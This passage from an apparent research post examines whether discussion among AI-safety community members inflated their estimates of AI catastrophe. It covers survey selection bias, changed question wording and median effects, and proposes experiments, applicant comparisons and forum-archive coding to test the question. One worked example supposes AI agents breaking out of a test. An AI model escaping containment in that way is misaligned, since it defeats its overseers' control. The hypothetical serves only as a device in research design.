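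Insider surveys have the same problem. Bensinger sent his survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, according to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. People invited to a summit on existential risk have mostly already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. The makers admit that the sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They found people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

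A community can appear to be growing more worried because its less worried members leave. Say that half of a group of 200 people put the risk at 5% and the other half put it at 30%, so the average and the median are both 17.5%. Each year a fifth of the less worried members leave to work on something else, as does one in twenty of the more worried members, and nobody joins. After five years, about 33 less worried and 77 more worried members remain. The average is now 22.5% and the median is 30%. A survey of current members would record a rise even though nobody had changed their mind.

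Nobody knows how often moderates leave the AI safety community. The writer who gave up on its arguments after reading David Deutsch is one example, but many others could have left without writing about it. At AI companies, the more worried employees may be the ones who leave. Coxon left because he was worried, and each departure like his lowers the average estimate among the remaining employees and can raise the average among outside critics.

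Selection also affects surveys of outsiders, because most people who receive them don't answer. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the December 2024 survey and got responses from about 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the previous round because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

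Refusals like his could double a median. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 400 would answer 10% and 600 would answer 5%. If a tenth of each group responds, 40 people say 10% and 60 say 5%, so the median is 5%. If 13% of the more worried group and 8% of the less worried group respond, 52 people say 10% and 48 say 5%, so the median is 10%. The overall response rate is 10% in both cases, so readers couldn't detect the change from it.

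The bias could just as well be towards optimism. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so its sample probably contains too few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Selection may have affected any of the group figures, but it cannot explain Carlsmith's revision, because he was revising his own estimate.

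### Changed wording

In the 2008 survey, insiders estimated the chance of extinction. The 2021 survey covered a drastically worse future, and the 2026 survey covered extinction or permanent disempowerment. The last two outcomes are broader than extinction alone, so estimates should have risen even if opinion had stayed the same. One person at the summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. The wording of a question can also affect estimates. The same 44 people answered both of Bensinger's questions in 2021, and their median answers were 20% to the first and 30% to the second.

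Machine-learning researchers answered the same question in 2023 and 2024, so changed wording does not explain the rise in their estimates. But the rise may be smaller than it looks, because their mean went up by only about 2 percentage points. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when very few people change their answer. If 51 out of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if just two people switch from 5% to 10%.

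In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways, and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. With at least one wording, therefore, the median reached 10% a year before the headline figure did. Comparing that question with the headline question from another year could show a rise, a fall or no change.

The figure 10% appears in several unrelated claims. It is the machine-learning researchers' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment at any time, and Hubinger's lower limit for extinction within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that a panel of more than 270 experts, assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave a 10% chance of AI causing more than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. A very costly cyberattack could meet that definition without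 killing anybody.

### Discussion

None of the group surveys measured people's estimates before and after they talked to each other, so the figures cannot show directly whether discussion raised anyone's estimate. The insiders had been talking to each other for years before they took the surveys, and some people at the summit may have read other participants' memos before filling in theirs.

The gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates shows no sign of having grown since 2021, though it should have grown if discussion had kept pushing the community's estimates up. The insiders' median stayed between 20% and 30%, while the machine-learning researchers' median doubled. In log-odds, the gap was between 1.6 and 2.1 when Bensinger's results are compared with the researchers' 5%, and 1.1 in the latest surveys. This is a rough test, and the samples and questions differ so much that the narrowing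 may not be real.

This is some evidence against strong polarization in recent years, but much weaker evidence about earlier years. The figures would look the same if the community had polarized before 2021 and then run out of new arguments, or if its members were already convinced when they joined.

Outsiders are also an imperfect comparison group, because the community's arguments may reach them too. Machine-learning researchers read the news, and some have colleagues who work on safety. Discussion could therefore raise estimates in both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged.

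Carlsmith's revision has the fewest of these problems, since neither selection nor a change of question explains it. But he worked among people whose job was to study AI risk, and AI systems improved a great deal in the year between his two estimates, so either could have changed his mind.

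## What evidence could show whether discussion raised the estimates?

To learn what Joe Carlsmith's colleagues contributed to the rise in his estimate, one would need to know what he would have estimated if he had followed the same news without talking to them. Similarly, for the whole community, one would need to know how the same people's estimates would differ if they had received the same news without like-minded discussion.

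Suppose a woman put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% five years ago and puts it at 30% today. Suppose also that she would now say 22% if she had read the same papers and incident reports but never discussed them with other worried people. In log-odds, her estimate has risen by 1.35, of which 0.93 comes from the papers and reports and 0.42 from discussion. Nobody can observe the 22%, because she did have those discussions, so researchers have to estimate it from other people who resemble her.

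They also have to decide what to compare like-minded discussion with. If she had discussed the news with sceptics instead of keeping it to herself, she might have ended up below 22%, and discussion among the worried would seem to have had a larger effect. Friends also pass on news, so if she would have missed an important paper without them, a comparison that holds the news fixed leaves out that part of their influence.

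### A randomized experiment

In the basic design that *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* describes, researchers assign people to groups at random between the first survey and the discussion. To study P(doom) this way, they could recruit people who already worry more than the public does. Everyone would privately estimate the probability of the same precisely defined catastrophe by the same date. A lottery would then give each worried person one of five tasks:

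- discuss the risk with five other worried people;
- discuss it in a group of three worried people and three sceptics;
- read the arguments from one of the like-minded groups, each written out once, without names or estimates;
- see other worried participants' estimates, without any reasons;
- do nothing except answer again.

Everyone would give a second private estimate immediately afterwards and a third some months later. The people who only answer again would show how far estimates drift because of news, regression to the mean or being asked twice. The table gives the change beyond that drift that each mechanism predicts among worried participants.

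| Mechanism | Like-minded discussion | Mixed discussion | Arguments alone | Others' estimates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | Rise, if most unheard arguments point to a high risk | Fall, if the sceptics know more new arguments | About the same as like-minded discussion | Little change |
| Social comparison | Rise, if high estimates earn respect | Rise, if people compare themselves only with their own side | No change | Rise |
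| Self-categorization | Rise, if members have calmer outsiders in mind | Larger rise, because the outsiders are in the room | Little change | Rise, if people see the estimates as typical of their own group |
| Repeated expression | Rise, mostly among those who talk most | Smaller rise, because sceptics rarely repeat worried people's points | No change | No change |

Mixed discussion is useful because argument and comparison theories make opposite predictions for divided groups, as *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* pointed out. The estimates-only task is harder to interpret, since people may think of reasons for the numbers they see. The researchers could give half of these participants an unrelated writing task, as Burnstein and Vinokur did, so that they have no time to think of reasons.

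*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with both one-sided and two-sided groups. The researchers measured how far each person's answer was from the middle of a seven-point scale. During discussion, this distance rose by 0.32 points in one-sided groups and by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant, in two-sided groups. The estimated difference was 0.23 points after adjusting for topic, starting views and demographics. So the difference between like-minded and mixed discussion can be large enough to detect, but the result doesn't show which mechanism causes it. The measure would also be misleading in a study of P(doom), because a rise from 20% to 30% moves a person closer to the middle of the scale. Researchers would do better to record the change in log-odds, and to decide beforehand how to treat answers of 0% and 100%, which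 have no finite log-odds.

Kestin and Soares asked the same people about AI catastrophe, and how confident they were in their answers, before and after their Harvard event. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). The confidence question is worth copying because growing confidence is one proposed cause of polarization. In a randomized experiment, researchers could check whether people become more confident just from seeing that others agree.

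Dropout can also distort the measured change. Of the roughly 180 people at the Harvard event, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 answered both. If people who found the event unconvincing left early, the measured rise is too large. A follow-up some months later would probably lose more people, so the researchers would have to check whether each task lost the same kinds of people.

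### How many people would it take?

The usual formula for the number of people needed for each task is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s²/d²) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here d is the difference the researchers want to detect, s is the standard deviation of people's changes, and m is the size of a group. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how similar the changes are among people who talked together. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists.

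Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.4 log-odds, which would move an estimate from 20% to 27%. If participants did not influence one another, each task would need 98 people. In groups of six with a correlation of 0.2, the last factor in the formula is 2, so each task needs 196 people, or 33 groups. To detect a difference of 0.2, the researchers would need four times as many people per task, or 784 people in 131 groups. The standard deviation and the correlation are guesses that a pilot study would have to check.

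Researchers who ignored the correlation would stop at 98 people, have much less power than they thought, and be too likely to call a chance difference significant. Brauer and colleagues avoided this by treating each group as a single observation. Their first study had 35 groups, so 33 is a realistic number for one task.

People who work alone don't influence one another, so about 100 would be enough for each of the three solitary tasks. Only half of each mixed group is worried, so under the same assumptions it would take about 46 mixed groups to match the precision of the 33 like-minded ones. The whole experiment would need roughly 640 worried people and 140 sceptics, before allowing for dropout.

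Recruiting enough worried people would be difficult but possible. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 AI safety fellows in 2026, so the experiment would have to recruit between a quarter and a third of them. Newcomers would be better participants, since long-standing members may have already heard most of the arguments. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot study, suggests that people close to the community will accept random assignment. In that study, 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China, after about half of them were given a crisis scenario to read.

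Even a large experiment would measure the effect of only an hour or a few weeks of discussion, while members of the community have talked for years. An early rise in estimates could fade, or it could grow as people choose friends and jobs that suit their new view. Still, if newcomers' estimates did not rise in the experiment, it would be harder to argue that ordinary conversation had raised the community's estimates.

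### Applicants who narrowly missed a place

AI safety courses and fellowships accept some applicants and reject others. If all applicants stated their P(doom) when they applied and again 18 months later, researchers could compare those who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The comparison would be fair if the two groups were alike at the start, as they would be if luck decided the close cases.

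BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 20% of the strongest participants in one course had received only a "neutral" rating as applicants. BlueDot concluded that its selection had some predictive power but was far from accurate.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, audited 17 AI safety programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. She proposes comparing applicants on either side of the admission threshold, with working full-time on AI safety as the main outcome. In the comments, the course provider ML4Good wrote that it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. That study would be about careers, but it could easily include a question about P(doom).

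Estimates are harder to study than careers, because anyone can look up where a person works, but researchers have to survey people to learn their estimates. MATS, a research fellowship, got answers from 46% of its alumni, and rejected applicants have less reason to reply. Researchers would also have to pool several programmes, because the cohorts are small. Thomas-Walters puts them at 60 people for MATS and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs.

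Selectors may also favour applicants who already share the programme's view of the risk. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analyses 2,199 applications to MATS, each scored for the alignment of the applicant's "theory of change" (their account of how their work will do good). Applicants in the top fifth on this score were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the bottom fifth. If the score partly reflects worry about AI, accepted applicants will on average be more worried than rejected ones before the fellowship begins. Estimates collected beforehand would show this difference, and comparing only applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out should reduce it.

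The main flaw in this comparison is that it can't separate the effect of discussion from the other effects of the course, even if the two groups match perfectly. Successful applicants also get readings, teachers, new friends and perhaps a job. If their estimates rise, the course has raised them, but the readings alone may have caused the entire increase.

James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh made a similar comparison for a 2023 conference of effective altruists in Australia. They surveyed attendees and non-attendees before the conference and six months after it, and found no significant effect on behaviour or attitudes. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* reports that comparing 38 attendees with 40 others gave only a 22.8% chance of detecting a difference of the size they seemed to observe. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group. The two groups also differed before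 the conference. People who had been accepted but could not attend would have made a better comparison group, but the team could not find enough of them at one event.

A lottery for places would remove the differences between the groups. Commenters on both studies suggested one, but others objected. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the program's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would be a serious loss if powerful AI is only a few years away. Others thought it unfair to turn away the best applicants at random. A lottery only among applicants whom the selectors cannot tell apart would meet much of this objection.

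### Insiders and outsiders after the same event

Researchers could also survey insiders and outsiders before and after a major incident and compare how their estimates change. Both groups receive the same news, but only the insiders discuss it at length with other worried people. If the insiders' estimates rise more than the outsiders', discussion might account for the difference.

This comparison works only if the news would have moved both groups equally without discussion. Suppose that AI agents break out of a test. Outsiders are surprised, and think such an escape is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Insiders half expected it, and think it is only 1.5 times as likely. Suppose also that discussion raises the insiders' estimates by 0.4 log-odds.

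| Group | Before | After the news | After two weeks | Total change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 20% | 27.3% | 35.9% | +0.81 |
| Outsiders | 5% | 13.6% | 13.6% | +1.10 |

The insiders' total rise is 0.29 smaller than the outsiders'. A researcher who had only the first and last surveys would conclude that discussion had lowered the insiders' estimates, when it had raised them by 0.4. The researcher could make the opposite mistake if insiders understood an incident's importance better than outsiders did.

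Another survey on the day of the incident would help, because it could record the insiders' estimates before they had talked much. But researchers cannot know in advance when to send it, and new facts may come out over the next two weeks. They would need a standing panel that answers the same question every month, and an incident about which little more is learned after the first day.

### Private and public estimates

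If people in the community give higher estimates when others can hear them, group pressure is affecting what they say. A researcher could test this by surveying members and telling a random half that their answers will appear under their names. This would be better than comparing the numbers members give on podcasts with those in anonymous surveys, because the people who appear on podcasts are unusual.

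Research on politics suggests that people misjudge this kind of pressure. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* reports ten studies with 4,535 people on how American partisans expect their own side to react if they depart from the party's usual view. They expect a worse reaction than they would get. Similarly, a worried researcher who thinks an estimate of 3% would disappoint her colleagues might keep quiet even if she is wrong about them. If many researchers do the same, the community hears fewer low estimates than its members hold.

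The main flaw in comparing public and private estimates is that a gap shows pressure on what people say, which may not have changed what they believe. Finding no gap is just as ambiguous. If members give 30% both in public and in private, discussion may have raised their private estimates to 30% years ago, or they may have already held that estimate when they joined.

### Old arguments and new ones in forum archives

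LessWrong and the EA Forum hold years of dated posts and replies, so researchers can look for changes in the arguments as well as in the estimates. They could use the method Brauer and colleagues used to code the Colorado students' conversations. Brauer and colleagues split each transcript into separate ideas and sorted these into positions, arguments and irrelevant remarks. They classified each argument as one nobody in the group had made before, one the speaker was repeating, or one the speaker had taken from someone else.

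The study used two rules to decide when an argument had been repeated. The strict rule required nearly identical wording, while the lenient rule required only the same idea. The lenient rule gave clearer results. Two coders who did not know how far each group had polarized worked independently, then settled their differences by discussion. After a lot of training, they agreed on more than 99% of decisions in the first two groups.

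On a forum, coders would also record which side each argument favours. If estimates rose mainly after periods in which new arguments for a high risk outnumbered new ones against it, that would support persuasive arguments theory. If estimates kept rising through years when most arguments were repeats, double-counting or repeated expression would be a better explanation. Researchers would need dated estimates from the same writers and would have to allow for the effect of news. Recording who replied to whom, as Westwood did for face-to-face deliberation, would also help, because a reply to an argument is better evidence that someone has read it than its presence on the site.

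Coding takes a lot of work. Brauer and colleagues coded only about half of the statements from the sixteen groups they transcribed, although the statements were very short. For a large forum, researchers could code a random sample of threads from each year. Rating the quality of each argument separately may add little information, because in the Colorado study these ratings correlated 0.93 with the number of arguments.

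The main flaw of archives is that they record what people wrote, but not what they read or heard at work. An argument that forum members have known since 2015 is new to a student who first reads it in 2026. Worry can also lead to discussion, because people who grow more worried for some other reason may then write more posts about their worries.

### What people remember

Asking members whether talking to one another had raised their estimates would be much easier, but it would give weak evidence, because people are poor at noticing this kind of change.

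Keating, Van Boven and Judd (2016), in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, had students talk about politics for 15 minutes in small like-minded groups. In the first experiment, about 80 students discussed whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. In the second, about 350 discussed the choice between Obama and Mitt Romney in 2012. After the discussion, the students stated their attitude again and tried to recall the one they had given beforehand.

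According to CU Boulder's *Like-minded discourse breeds extremism* (2016), discussion made students' attitudes more extreme, but the students remembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been. Those in the first experiment did not notice that they had changed at all. Those in the second noticed some change but underestimated it. Students in the second experiment who did not discuss anything misjudged their own change less.

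Keating and colleagues think that people reconstruct their earlier attitude from their present one. Students who had given the same answer before the discussion tended to remember different ones if their views differed afterwards. *Having pity on our victims to save ourselves*, a paper on how people see their past selves, summarises older research that suggests the same. Most people believe that attitudes are fairly stable, so they recall an old one by starting from what they think now and assuming that it was similar.

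Surveys that ask people to recall their earlier estimates could mismeasure the effect of discussion. Suppose a man's estimate rose from 10% to 25% over a year of conversations, but he now remembers starting at 18%. He will report a rise of 7 points instead of 15, and a survey of people like him would make the effect of discussion look modest. A survey could also exaggerate the effect among people who think of joining the community as a conversion, because they may expect a large change and remember having been less worried than they were.

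The students' discussions were short and concerned politics, and each discussion in the second experiment had a leader with extreme views. An old post or survey answer is much better evidence of a person's earlier estimate than their memory of it. But a person who has both their earlier and later estimates still has to guess why they differ, as did the participants in the 2023 collaboration who credited public attention for their lower estimates.

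### Telling a shift from an error

Suppose a well-run experiment found that like-minded discussion raised P(doom) by 0.4 log-odds. The participants might still have been right to move, since people who pool separate evidence should often end up more extreme. A comparison group that only read the arguments would help show whether they were. If that group's estimates also rose by 0.4, the arguments were enough to produce the shift, and one could then examine whether they were sound. If its estimates rose by only 0.1, something else about the discussion produced most of the rise. Some of that effect could be legitimate, because people in a conversation can ask questions and clear up misunderstandings.

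Other people's estimates can also be informative without their arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the 2023 collaboration, named separating this influence from the wish to fit in as a goal for future work. An experiment could do this by showing participants other people's estimates and truthfully telling some participants that those people had seen new evidence before answering, and the rest that those people had not.

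Researchers could test accuracy directly by also asking participants to forecast nearer events, such as twenty AI developments that might happen within two years. Suppose discussion raises their forecast for each one from 30% to 45%. The Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts, would fall from 0.270 to 0.248 if nine of the twenty happened, but rise from 0.170 to 0.223 if only four did. The questions would need to be varied, because a single breakthrough or slowdown could decide many similar ones.

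Good forecasts about the next two years would be only indirect evidence about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much people should trust a side's estimate of catastrophe if that side proves more accurate by 2030. In their example of a fairly informative question, a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happened, her estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. The more likely outcome would therefore move her by less than 5 percentage points. If years of discussion had raised her estimate from 15% to 25%, that outcome would do little to show whether the increase was justified.
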